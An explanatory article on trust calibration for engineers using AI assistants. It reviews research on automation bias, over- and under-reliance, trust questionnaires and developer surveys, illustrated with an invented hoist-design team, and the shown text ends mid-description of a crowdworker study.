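# Trust calibration for engineers who use AI assistants: over-trust, under-trust and the checklists meant to correct them

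## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance in engineering work

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a system to how well the system performs. The idea comes from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review from which most later work takes its terms, describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. It also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Engineers now risk both over-trust and under-trust with AI assistants, which are programs built on large language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text and code). The assistants write code, draft requirements, run calculations and propose designs. Much of their output is correct,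 but some is wrong, and the errors can look like correct work.

A team of three is designing a warehouse hoist. The team and its figures are invented. Ines does the strength calculations, Tomas writes the requirements and Ruth maintains the hoist's controller software. They also review one another's work, so each handles all three kinds of output. One morning the assistant gives them a bending stress for the main beam, a draft requirement for the emergency stop and a code change that limits the lowering speed. Somebody has to accept, check or reject each output.

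The beam is 3 m long, rests on a support at each end and carries a 10 kN load at its middle. The largest bending moment is the load times the span divided by four, or 7.5 kN·m. With a section modulus of 53 cm³ (a measure of how well the beam's shape resists bending), the stress is about 142 MPa, above the team's limit of 120 MPa. The assistant treated the load as if it were spread evenly along the beam, divided by eight instead of four, and returned 71 MPa in a tidy layout with the right units. If Ines accepts that figure, the hoist will have a beam stressed beyond the team's limit. Checking the calculation by hand would take her a few minutes and reveal the error. If she always rejected the assistant's calculations and did them herself, she would avoid this error but waste time whenever the assistant was right.

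In 2026, the assistants available to such a team range from code completion, which proposes the next few lines as the developer types, to agents that carry out a whole task by editing several files, running the tests and returning a finished change. Between these are chat tools that explain code or work a calculation on request. The older research covers this range unevenly. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust and found two main roles for the automation. In cooperation, the user sees a prompt and follows or rejects it; in delegation, the system works largely without the user. Code completion is cooperation. An agent comes close to delegation, since one acceptance may cover many small decisions that nobody reviewed. Most of the delegation studies in the survey concerned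 self-driving vehicles. None of the surveyed studies took place in the field, and 29 of the laboratory studies recruited students, while eight recruited experts. Applying their results to an engineer who supervises an agent therefore requires some care.

### How the three terms come apart

Trust is a user's willingness to rely on a system when its output may be wrong. Trustworthiness is how well the system performs a given task under given conditions. Reliance is the behavior of accepting, using or acting on an output.

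Lee and See relate trust to reliance through a chain taken from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude, which is trust. The attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour, which is reliance, if circumstances allow. Other writers, including Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in a much-cited 1995 definition, describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which Lee and See would class as an intention. The difference matters little to an engineer, because both accounts distinguish trust from the act of relying. This distinction matters in practice because trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each change while the other two stay the same.

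Suppose the vendor replaces the assistant's model over a weekend and the new version makes more mistakes with units. The assistant is now less trustworthy. Ines does not know about the change, so on Monday she trusts the assistant as much as she did on Friday and accepts its figures as often.

Tomas hears from a friend at another firm about an assistant that made up a clause of a safety standard. He then trusts the assistant he uses less, and Lee and See count gossip and reputation among the things that affect trust. His assistant has not got worse, and he doesn't use it differently, because a company rule already requires him to compare every draft with the standard.

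Ruth has a release due on Friday afternoon and accepts a change from her AI assistant that she would have reread earlier in the week. She is relying on the assistant more, though her trust in it hasn't changed. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list saving time and reducing workload among the motives that shape reliance alongside trust. Lee and See describe the opposite case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to switch it on.

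Ruth may also accept the assistant's code despite having little faith in it, because she expects the test suite to catch any errors. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, call this "trust laundering", in which weak trust in an output turns into stronger trust in the reviews and tests around it. They argue for this idea but do not measure how common it is. If they are right, anyone who wants to know whether Ruth's trust is well placed has to examine the tests as well as the assistant.

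### Whether "trust" is the right word for a tool

Some philosophers argue that we can rely on a machine but not trust it, because we can trust only something that can betray us. We feel betrayed when a colleague breaks a promise, but at most disappointed when a ladder breaks. Wischnewski and colleagues report this distinction and add that users often treat automated systems as if they had intentions, and so go from relying on them to trusting them.

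The dispute over trust in AI is also political. Baltes and colleagues report that Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, dismissed "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense and complained that companies used the principle for ethics washing (using ethical language as cover). Other philosophers defend applying the word "trust" to AI, either by adapting theories of trust to fit AI or by treating trust in AI as a separate kind from trust in people.

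A related view is that trust rules out monitoring, because nobody can betray a person who is watching. On that view, Ines stops trusting the assistant when she recomputes the stress. Mayer and his co-authors instead define trust without regard to whether the trusting party can monitor the other.

The objection depends on whether trust requires someone who could betray it. If trust just means willingness to rely on an output that may be wrong, it doesn't, and Ines still has to decide what to do with the figure of 71 MPa. The suspicion of marketing is harder to dismiss, because a vendor can promise to "increase trust" without promising anything about how often its product is right.

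Baltes and colleagues criticize several studies of coding assistants, some with authors employed by the companies that sell such tools, for treating the rate at which developers accept suggestions as a measure of trust. They also searched 2,670 papers published from 2022 to 2024 in five leading software engineering conferences and journals, and found 58 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of the 58 defined it and one built on an established model of trust. The search would have missed papers that discuss trust under another name, but these counts are so low that including such papers would probably change little. For *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 papers on language models in software engineering and surveyed 25 practitioners. They likewise complain that writers use trust, distrust and trustworthiness interchangeably.

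An engineer might accept nine suggestions in ten because the assistant is excellent, because she doesn't check them, because her deadline is tight, or because she has a good test suite. Baltes and colleagues also point out that many developers use assistants whose accuracy they doubt, which would be odd if use were the same as trust. Acceptance rates may still be a rough proxy for trust in narrower uses, such as comparing two ways of displaying the same suggestions.

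### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe well-placed trust by three properties. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Over-trust is trust that exceeds that capability, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. With poor resolution, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment.

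The hoist team can put rough numbers on this by comparing the share of outputs that each person expects to be correct with the true share. The expected share is a stand-in for trust, which is not strictly a number.

| Kind of output | Truly correct | Ines expects | Tomas expects | Ruth expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam calculations | 95% | 80% | 83% | 75% |
| Requirement drafts | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
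| Code changes | 65% | 80% | 77% | 45% |

Ines's average trust in the assistant is exactly right, so a single question about the assistant as a whole would show her to be perfectly calibrated. But her trust lacks functional specificity. Because she holds one opinion of the entire system, she under-trusts its beam calculations and over-trusts its code. Tomas distinguishes the three tasks and ranks them correctly, but his resolution is poor because his estimates span only 6 points when the true spread is 30. Ruth has good resolution and specificity, but her trust is 20 points too low on every task, so she will spend time rechecking work that did not need it.

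Specificity by function is common sense among developers, at least in principle. Khati and colleagues give the example of someone who relies on a model for boilerplate (routine code that varies little between projects) but hesitates to let it write test cases. Specificity in time is more demanding because trust has to follow changes in capability from moment to moment, including changes caused by the situation. The assistant may do well on beams when Ines supplies the support conditions and badly when it has to infer them from a sketch, so her trust ought to drop for the second request even though the tool and the type of task are the same.

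Trust can also be at the right level without good evidence. Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which matches the trustee's actual performance, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. If Tomas guesses that 80% of requirement drafts are sound and happens to be right, his trust is well grounded but not justified. If he relied on a forged test report that looked careful, his trust would be justified but not well grounded. The lucky guess seems riskier in daily work, because nothing would prompt Tomas to revise it after the next model update.

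### Misuse, disuse and the two errors of automation bias

Errors of trust cause harm through behaviour, and the standard terms for that behaviour come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is its neglect or underuse. They also define abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it, and note that it can promote both misuse and disuse. An example would be a manager who makes the assistant compulsory for every calculation and halves the time for review.

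The same sort of aid can produce misuse in one setting and disuse in another. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, compares two sets of experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three quarters of a second. When the students saw an automated detector's verdict before giving their own, they erred with probability 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so misuse outweighed disuse. In the other experiments, they answered first and saw the verdict afterwards. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons, and 81% of those who had learned that the detector did far better than they did still chose their own. The results are not fully comparable, since the first set measured single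 judgments and the second a bet on overall performance. Even so, one procedure is not enough to classify people as trusting or distrustful.

Misuse often takes the form of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka distinguishes two resulting errors. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the aid failed to flag it. Ruth makes one if the assistant reviews her code without warning her about the brake timer and she never checks the timer herself. A commission error means following an aid's wrong advice without verifying it, or even despite contrary evidence. Ines would make one if she used the 71 MPa figure despite the estimate of 140 MPa in her own notebook.

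Skitka's first experiment produced both errors in the laboratory. Eighty undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft, tracking a moving target with a joystick, reporting waypoints on a map and responding when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. These students learned beforehand that the aid could fail but that the instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six directives. About 23% followed all six, and only one student followed none.

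The students over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. Its announcements and directives were each 94% reliable, but the students put both figures at around 82%. Students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall than those without it, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68, so taking it away would have made their performance worse. These numbers may not carry over to engineers, because the students had seconds to react and a joystick to attend to, whereas Ines can stop and think. But a low opinion of an aid does not guarantee that its user will check it, so telling a team how fallible its assistant is may not cure over-reliance.

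### Three instruments that share the name "checklist"

Suppose that the hoist team's manager now asks for "an AI checklist". Three quite different documents could come back.

On a trust questionnaire, Ines, Tomas and Ruth rate statements about the assistant, and the result describes the three of them. On a system scorecard, the team rates the assistant for a task before or during its adoption, so the result describes the assistant. An engineer applies an output checklist to a single output before using it, with checks such as verifying the units and support conditions and making a rough estimate by hand.

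Confusing them leads to poor decisions. If the manager approves the assistant for strength calculations because the team rated it highly on the questionnaire, he is mistaking the team's attitude for the tool's performance. If the scorecard records 95% of beam calculations as correct, Ines still can't tell from it whether this morning's figure is among the other 5%. The output checklist may well catch an error in that figure, but it does little to show whether the assistant is worth having.

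The questionnaire alone also cannot show whether trust is too high or too low, because it does not measure what the system can do. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded studies from their survey if they recorded a change in users' trust without comparing it to the system's capabilities, because such studies cannot show whether the change was an improvement.

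## How to measure whether trust is too high or too low

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. But an engineering manager usually wants to know whether engineers are accepting wrong outputs or redoing good ones. That requires recording which outputs were correct and what the engineer did with each.

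### The 12-item trust questionnaire

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used questionnaire in 2000, for automation in general. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Jian and her co-authors found a correlation of about −0.95 between the two sets of ratings and concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. Many later researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12 into a single trust score.

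Scharowski and colleagues tested whether a single score can measure both trust and distrust in AI. They showed 1,485 US residents two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car, with one system performing well and the other badly. The bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Trust ratings averaged 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, with similar figures for the cars. But trust and distrust correlated at only −0.70.

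The researchers then compared two statistical models of the answers, one with a single attitude behind all 12 ratings and one with trust and distrust as separate attitudes. They wanted a value below 0.06 on a common index of misfit, but the single-attitude model scored 0.157 and the two-attitude model 0.103. The two-attitude model fit better and met two of their other targets. An earlier validation by Spain and colleagues, for automation other than AI, had also found two factors.

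The trust and distrust items may seem to measure separate things only because people sometimes misread negatively worded statements. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but think theory supports the distinction anyway. They advise researchers to average the seven trust items and the five distrust items separately and never to combine them.

In an invented example, one engineer has learned that the assistant explains code well but makes up clauses of standards, so she averages 6 on both the trust items and the distrust items. A new colleague who has barely used the assistant averages 3 on trust and 1.8 on distrust. Both get a combined score of 4.33, which hides the fact that the first engineer has strong opinions based on experience and the second has hardly any opinion.

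Two separate scores still don't show whether trust is at the right level. The good chatbot answered every question in its video correctly and got a trust score of 4.57 out of 7. That might reflect under-trust or sensible caution after a few easy questions, and no point on the scale corresponds to 80% or 95% of answers being correct. The scores are more useful for comparisons, such as between two versions of an assistant or one team's ratings before and after training.

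The share of outputs an engineer expects to be correct, as in the hoist team's table, is easier to compare with the assistant's measured accuracy. But a single home-made question captures only part of what people mean by trust, and Scharowski and colleagues warn that results from such questions are hard to compare across studies.

*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) also proposes to measure reliance as a percentage. In the planned study, a player sorts puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt in a computer game and decides what share of the work to give to a robot called Otto, which can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. The game pauses every 20 pieces to ask how much the player trusts Otto. The paper describes the design but reports no results. Engineers will probably learn less from the study than they would like, because Otto is sometimes too slow but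 never sorts a piece wrongly. The player can see a missed piece go past, but an engineer may not notice a wrong beam stress because it can look just like a right one.

### Counting accepted errors and rejected correct outputs

The over-reliance rate is the share of an assistant's wrong outputs that the user accepts. The under-reliance rate is the share of its correct outputs that the user rejects or redoes.

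Suppose an assistant produces 200 outputs, 160 correct and 40 wrong, and three engineers each decide which of the 200 to accept. Engineer C accepts 80% at random without reading them.

| | Engineer A | Engineer B | Engineer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted, of 160 | 150 | 100 | 128 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 40 | 24 | 4 | 32 |
| Share of all outputs accepted | 87% | 52% | 80% |
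| Over-reliance rate | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| Under-reliance rate | 6.25% | 37.5% | 20% |

Engineer A accepts too many wrong outputs, and Engineer B rejects too many correct ones. Engineer C accepts the same share of wrong outputs as of correct ones, but C's overall acceptance rate equals the assistant's accuracy, so comparing only those two numbers would make C look the best calibrated of the three. Many experiments report the share of decisions that match the AI's, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction. A reader could not detect C's problem from that number alone.

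A simple check for this problem is to subtract the acceptance rate for wrong outputs from the rate for correct ones. The difference is about 34 percentage points for A, 52.5 for B and zero for C. B is therefore better than A at telling good outputs from bad, despite redoing 60 outputs that needed no work. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation. It separates two kinds of loss, one from following recommendations too often or too rarely and the other from failing to distinguish one case from another. C's loss is of the second kind, because C accepts 160 of the 200 outputs, the same number as an engineer with perfect judgment would.

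Both rates are necessary because an engineer can bring either one to zero by accepting or rejecting all advice. An engineer who rejects everything has an over-reliance rate of 0% but an under-reliance rate of 100%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Thirteen reported over-reliance as a separate measure, and only eight reported under-reliance. If a study measured only over-reliance, a warning label that merely made people reject more advice could look like a success.

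Trust is only one possible cause of these rates, so it makes sense to ask A what share of the outputs she expects to be correct, as well as counting her decisions. Showing her the assistant's real accuracy may help if she expects 95%, but it will probably change nothing if she already expects 80%.

The harder problem in practice is finding out which outputs were wrong, because the errors that everybody missed distort the measurement most. Suppose A's team discovers only 12 of the 24 errors she accepted. Its records will then show 28 wrong outputs instead of 40, an over-reliance rate of 43% instead of 60%, and an assistant that is 86% accurate instead of 80%.

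Small samples add to the uncertainty. B accepted four of 40 wrong outputs, and the 95% confidence interval around her 10% acceptance rate runs from about 4% to 23%. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, 200 outputs would contain only about ten errors. This is one reason to run trials with planted errors, where the organiser knows the answers in advance and can decide how many errors to include.

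### What each kind of error costs

Whether A or B does better depends on how much time each kind of mistake wastes. Assume that redoing a correct output wastes three hours and redoing a wrong one wastes none, because that work was needed anyway. If an accepted error takes 20 hours to find and repair later, A loses 24 × 20 + 10 × 3 = 510 hours and B loses 4 × 20 + 60 × 3 = 260. If it takes only three hours, A loses 102 hours and B loses 192.

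| Hours lost over 200 outputs | A | B | C | Accept everything | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted error costs 20 hours | 510 | 260 | 736 | 800 | 480 |
| Accepted error costs 3 hours | 102 | 192 | 192 | 120 | 480 |

Engineers A and B lose the same amount of time overall when each accepted error wastes 7.5 hours. B loses less if errors waste more than that, and A loses less if they waste less. Which engineer is better calibrated therefore depends on the work, and a team has to estimate its own losses before it sets targets for the two rates. A wrong stress value that reaches the built beam of the warehouse hoist would lose the team far more than 20 hours, while a wrong comment in a test script might lose it a few minutes.

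At 20 hours per error, A would do slightly better by ignoring the assistant and redoing everything. At three hours, B would do better by accepting everything without looking, and her careful reading leaves her no better off than C. An engineer can therefore be fairly good at spotting errors and still do worse than if she had accepted everything or redone everything, because she accepts too much or too little for the stakes.

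C does worse than the better of the two blanket rules at either price, which follows from a general point in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). People who cannot detect an AI's errors at all should always follow it if it performs better than they do on average, and never follow it if it performs worse. An engineer gains nothing by matching their acceptance rate to the system's accuracy unless they can tell which outputs to reject.

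The calculation leaves out the time spent reading and checking. If B spends 15 minutes on each output, that adds 50 hours to her total. This wouldn't change the ranking when errors take a long time to fix, but it might when they are quick to fix.

### Comparing decisions before and after advice

The over-reliance rate includes every wrong output that the engineer accepts, even when she would have made the same mistake without the assistant. This may be true of some of the 24 errors that Engineer A accepted. Schemmer and colleagues consider this a major disadvantage of simple acceptance rates, which cannot distinguish a person who judged the advice from one who happened to agree with it. In their alternative, set out in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022), people answer first, then see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer.

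Suppose the 200 outputs answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a beam stays below the team's 120 MPa limit, and A writes down her own answer before looking. In 140 cases she and the assistant agree, 120 times correctly and 20 times wrongly, and she keeps her answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from cases like these. Her reliance can be measured from the other 60 cases, where she and the assistant disagree.

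| A's first answer | Assistant's answer | What A does | Name of the outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer | Correct self-reliance | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Incorrect AI reliance | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer | Incorrect self-reliance | 10 |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative self-reliance is how often A kept her answer when it was correct and the advice was wrong, which is 16 / (16 + 4) = 80%. Relative AI reliance is how often she switched to the advice when it was correct and her own answer was wrong, which is 30 / (30 + 10) = 75%.

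Engineer A accepted 60% of the wrong outputs, but she gave up a correct answer in only four of the 24 cases where she did so. In the other 20, she had already made the same mistake herself. Her under-reliance rate was only 6.25%, but she rejected the assistant's help in ten of the 40 cases where she needed it.

Suppose instead that A's first answer had been right in all 40 cases where the assistant was wrong. She would have dropped 24 correct answers, and her relative self-reliance would be 16 / 40 = 40%. Her over-reliance rate would still be 60%, and 83% of her final answers would still be correct, but she would need different help. In the first case, she needs a check that doesn't depend on her own reasoning, such as a colleague's calculation or a physical test, while in the second she needs to trust her own results more.

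The simpler over-reliance rate is better for judging outcomes, because a beam stressed beyond the limit is just as dangerous even if Ines would have made the same mistake alone. The before-and-after ratios are more useful for finding the cause. Readers should also check how a study defines "over-reliance", since *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses the term only for cases in which a person abandons a correct answer.

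The method is harder to apply to much of what engineers do with assistants. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, but if the answer is a stress in MPa, Ines and the assistant can give different wrong answers, and the table doesn't cover that case. She also has to do the work before she sees the assistant's output, which is reasonable for a short beam calculation but not for a 400-line code change.

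Answering before seeing the tool's output may also change how much people rely on it. Dzindolet and colleagues found mainly over-reliance when students saw the soldier detector's verdict first, and mainly under-reliance when they answered first. A before-and-after test might therefore understate how often an engineer accepts outputs she sees before forming her own view.

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this kind of staged procedure. Twenty also recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one. So a team of engineers has few published rates it could sensibly compare with its own.

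### What engineers say about trust and checking

Surveys cover many more engineers but measure only self-reported trust and habits. The largest come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, whose 2025 survey drew 49,009 responses from 166 countries. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, and 47.1% used them daily. Shein (2025), in *Stack Overflow*, reports that 46% did not trust the tools' accuracy, up from 31% in 2024.

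The 84% includes people who only planned to use AI tools, and a developer can use an assistant every day while rejecting half of what it writes, so the figures don't establish that developers rely on tools they know to be bad. They also don't show whether trust was too high or too low. Erin Yepis, an analyst at Stack Overflow, told Shein that she had expected confidence to grow as the tools matured. Developers may have become too suspicious, or they may have corrected an earlier excess of trust. Determining which would require a record of how often the tools were right on these developers' work.

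Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, published on October 6, asked about trust more usefully. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that almost half of respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, and only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions. Of those who answered the question on use, 65.9% used coding assistants or agents. This is not a fall from the earlier 84% because, as Our World in Data explains, the survey used to ask about AI tools in the development process and now asks which kinds people use in their role at work. The 30,903 respondents were volunteers, many from Stack Overflow's own site and mailing list.

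Sonar, a company that sells code review, surveyed over 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the previous year. According to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), a Japanese news report on the survey, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, while 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's version history).

This gap is smaller than it looks, because even someone who expects 99% of the code to work does not fully trust it. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* states in its headline that nearly half of developers don't check AI code, but this does not follow from the 48% who always check. The other 52% would include a developer who checks nine changes out of ten. If both figures cover all respondents, they imply that at least 48% had some doubt about AI code and sometimes committed it unchecked.

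Leaving AI-generated code unchecked may be sensible when the code hardly matters. ITPro reports that 88% of the developers in Sonar's survey used AI for prototypes, where a bug may do little harm, but 58% used it for business-critical internal software. The published figures don't show which of this code went unchecked. Sonar also has a commercial interest in people believing that developers review too little code, though this doesn't make its numbers wrong.

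Engineers outside software appear to check more, by their own account. Omni Calculator, an online calculator site, surveyed 403 US engineers and engineering students in January and February 2026. Buntz (2026), in *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI*, reports that 88.8% of the 347 who used AI trusted its results only with verification, 5.8% trusted them without hesitation, and 5.5% did not trust them at all. Asked how they verify results, 52.4% said they do a rough hand calculation and 29.4% said they consult a manual or textbook for comparison. Another 13.8% said they trust a result if the reasoning and steps look correct.

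That 13.8% is larger than the other two trust groups combined, so at least a few people who say they trust only with verification must count reading the steps as verification. This would be a weak check for the hoist's beam. The assistant's tidy layout used a real formula for the wrong kind of load, and Ines could follow every line without noticing. She would be more likely to find the error if she did her own rough calculation by hand, starting from the load and supports. We also can't tell from the survey how often people do what they say, and students probably face fewer consequences than practising engineers.

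*全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (IT之家, 2026) describes a 2026 survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Among developers with one or two years' experience, 60% thought the AI's solutions were at least slightly better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. Both groups could be right, because beginners write worse code on average and the AI's solutions may be better than theirs more often. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that beginners over-trust AI.

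*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that people's trust in AI doesn't match their use of it, but it draws on interviews with only eight graduate students in computer science. During the interviews, the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering topics, some of them deliberately wrong. They said they trusted teaching assistants more than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI but used it heavily because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student, who knew that AI makes mistakes, admitted to using it "way more than I probably should".

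The researchers argue that better accuracy or better explanations may not reduce this kind of reliance, because it was not governed by doubts about correctness. Eight interviews are enough to show that the pattern exists, but too few to show how common it is. The students also reported their own reliance, by which they mostly meant how often they turn to the AI. Someone who asks an assistant 20 questions a night and checks every answer relies on it heavily in that sense, but may accept almost none of its errors. One student mentioned being able to check the AI's answers in private.

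## Why engineers accept wrong outputs

An engineer who accepts a wrong output has usually already accepted many correct ones from the same assistant. Suppose Ines spends her first month recomputing every stress the assistant gives her and finds nearly all of them right. In the second month she is busier, and recomputing correct figures seems like the easiest work to drop, so she checks every other figure and later one in five. Then the assistant treats a central load as evenly spread, and she doesn't check that result. The beam goes into the design, and nothing goes wrong that week, so she has no reason to start checking more.

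An engineer's experience with an assistant misleads her because she finds most errors only by looking for them. Suppose the assistant gives her 1,000 stress values, 50 of them wrong, and recomputing a wrong value reveals the error 80% of the time.

| Share of outputs Ines checks | Errors she finds | Errors she accepts | Accuracy as it appears to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 10 | 96.0% |
| Half | 20 | 30 | 98.0% |
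| One in five | 8 | 42 | 99.2% |

The assistant is 95% accurate in every row, but it looks more accurate the less she checks. If she decides how much to check based on how accurate it looks, she will check less and less. Her over-reliance rate rises from 20% in the first row to 84% in the last.

A run of correct outputs is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An assistant that is right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting 20 outputs in a row right, and one that is right 99% of the time has about an 82% chance. Twenty correct outputs in a row are therefore only 2.3 times as likely to come from the better assistant, even if an engineer has checked every one properly.

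Some errors show up even if the engineer doesn't check the output. Code that doesn't compile fails immediately, and a beam may bend too far in a load test. But a security hole can stay in a program unnoticed for years, so the engineer who accepted it may never learn of the mistake.

### Where the attention goes

Researchers used to study automation bias separately from complacency, in which operators monitor an automated system too little. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both and argued that they overlap and that attention is central to each. A person with several tasks is likely to take attention away from one that a machine already seems to be handling. Complacency therefore appeared when people had to do other tasks by hand while the automation ran.

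Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. An expert's knowledge helps her spot an error only if she is looking at the right thing. Ines knows the formula for a central load, and she would probably see the wrong divisor if she read that line with the load diagram in mind. On a day when she is worrying about the hoist's gearbox, she may read only the answer. Long experience with a good assistant could make this worse, because most past checks will have found nothing. The review's model includes this effect as "learned carelessness", in which people who skip checks and suffer no consequences become more inclined to skip them.

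Ines can also follow wrong advice after doing the check. She might look at her own estimate and decide that the assistant's answer must be right instead. Or she might look at the load diagram, with its single arrow in the middle of the beam, and not notice that it contradicts the calculation. A manager who wants proof that engineers check their work couldn't detect this last mistake from a log, which would show only that Ines opened the drawing and spent two minutes on it.

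In a flight-simulator experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, students with an automated aid missed far more of the six events it failed to announce than students without one. The aided students did better on the 88 events for which the aid gave correct directions, responding correctly to 94%, compared with 82% for the unaided group. Both groups had the same gauges, so the aided students could have caught the six unannounced events too.

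The aided students tracked the moving target no better than the students without an aid. This fits the attention account less well, because they should have tracked it better if they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick. They also found the session just as difficult and reported as much effort. The aid evidently led them to watch the gauges less, but the experiment doesn't show what they did with the freed attention.

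### What warnings, colleagues and accountability change

Researchers have used simulated cockpits to test the remedies for automation bias that a manager would probably think of first: warning people about it, adding a second reviewer, and making each person answerable for what they accept. The results were mixed.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, under varying instructions. The crews were as likely as the solo performers to miss events that the automation failed to report (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directives (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, probably because people can check a directive they are given but have no prompt to look for an event the aid doesn't report. The same training might lead Ruth to look harder at a code change the assistant proposes, but it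 would do less to help her notice a faulty brake timer that the assistant's review never mentioned.

The result for crews matters for code review because many teams count on a second reader to catch what the first missed. If Ruth and her reviewer both start from the assistant's summary of the change, they may well overlook the same things. But the crews were tested in a simulated cockpit, so the result may not carry over to code review, and a reviewer who reads the change before the summary might do better than the second crew member did.

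In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on professional pilots in a flight simulator, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. However, this comparison was made after the fact, and conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, whatever they are told. It therefore only weakly supports the common company policy of reminding engineers that they remain responsible for every line an assistant writes.

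When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they also tended to "remember" cues that had not been present. They seem to have remembered the evidence they would have expected if the automation had been right. Similarly, some engineers who say in a survey that they always check AI-generated code may sincerely remember checks they never made.

Letting people experience failures looks more promising than telling them that failures happen. In a 2008 experiment, *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could be wrong. Those who had encountered failures then looked up more of the information needed to verify each diagnosis, though still not all of it. When the aid later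 gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to have been checking less.

A team could copy this by planting a few errors in the outputs that new engineers practise on. But the effect might wear off once Ines went back to an assistant that is right 95% of the time and the loop that made her check less started again. Bahner and her co-authors studied a small group over a short period, so their experiment can't show how often an engineer would need to repeat the exercise.

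### When rejecting an output takes more work

Accepting an output is often much easier for engineers than rejecting it. An engineer can accept a suggested function with one key, but after rejecting it has to write the function or explain to the assistant what was wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such an imbalance with 2,784 US crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online.

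Participants checked greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right value. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

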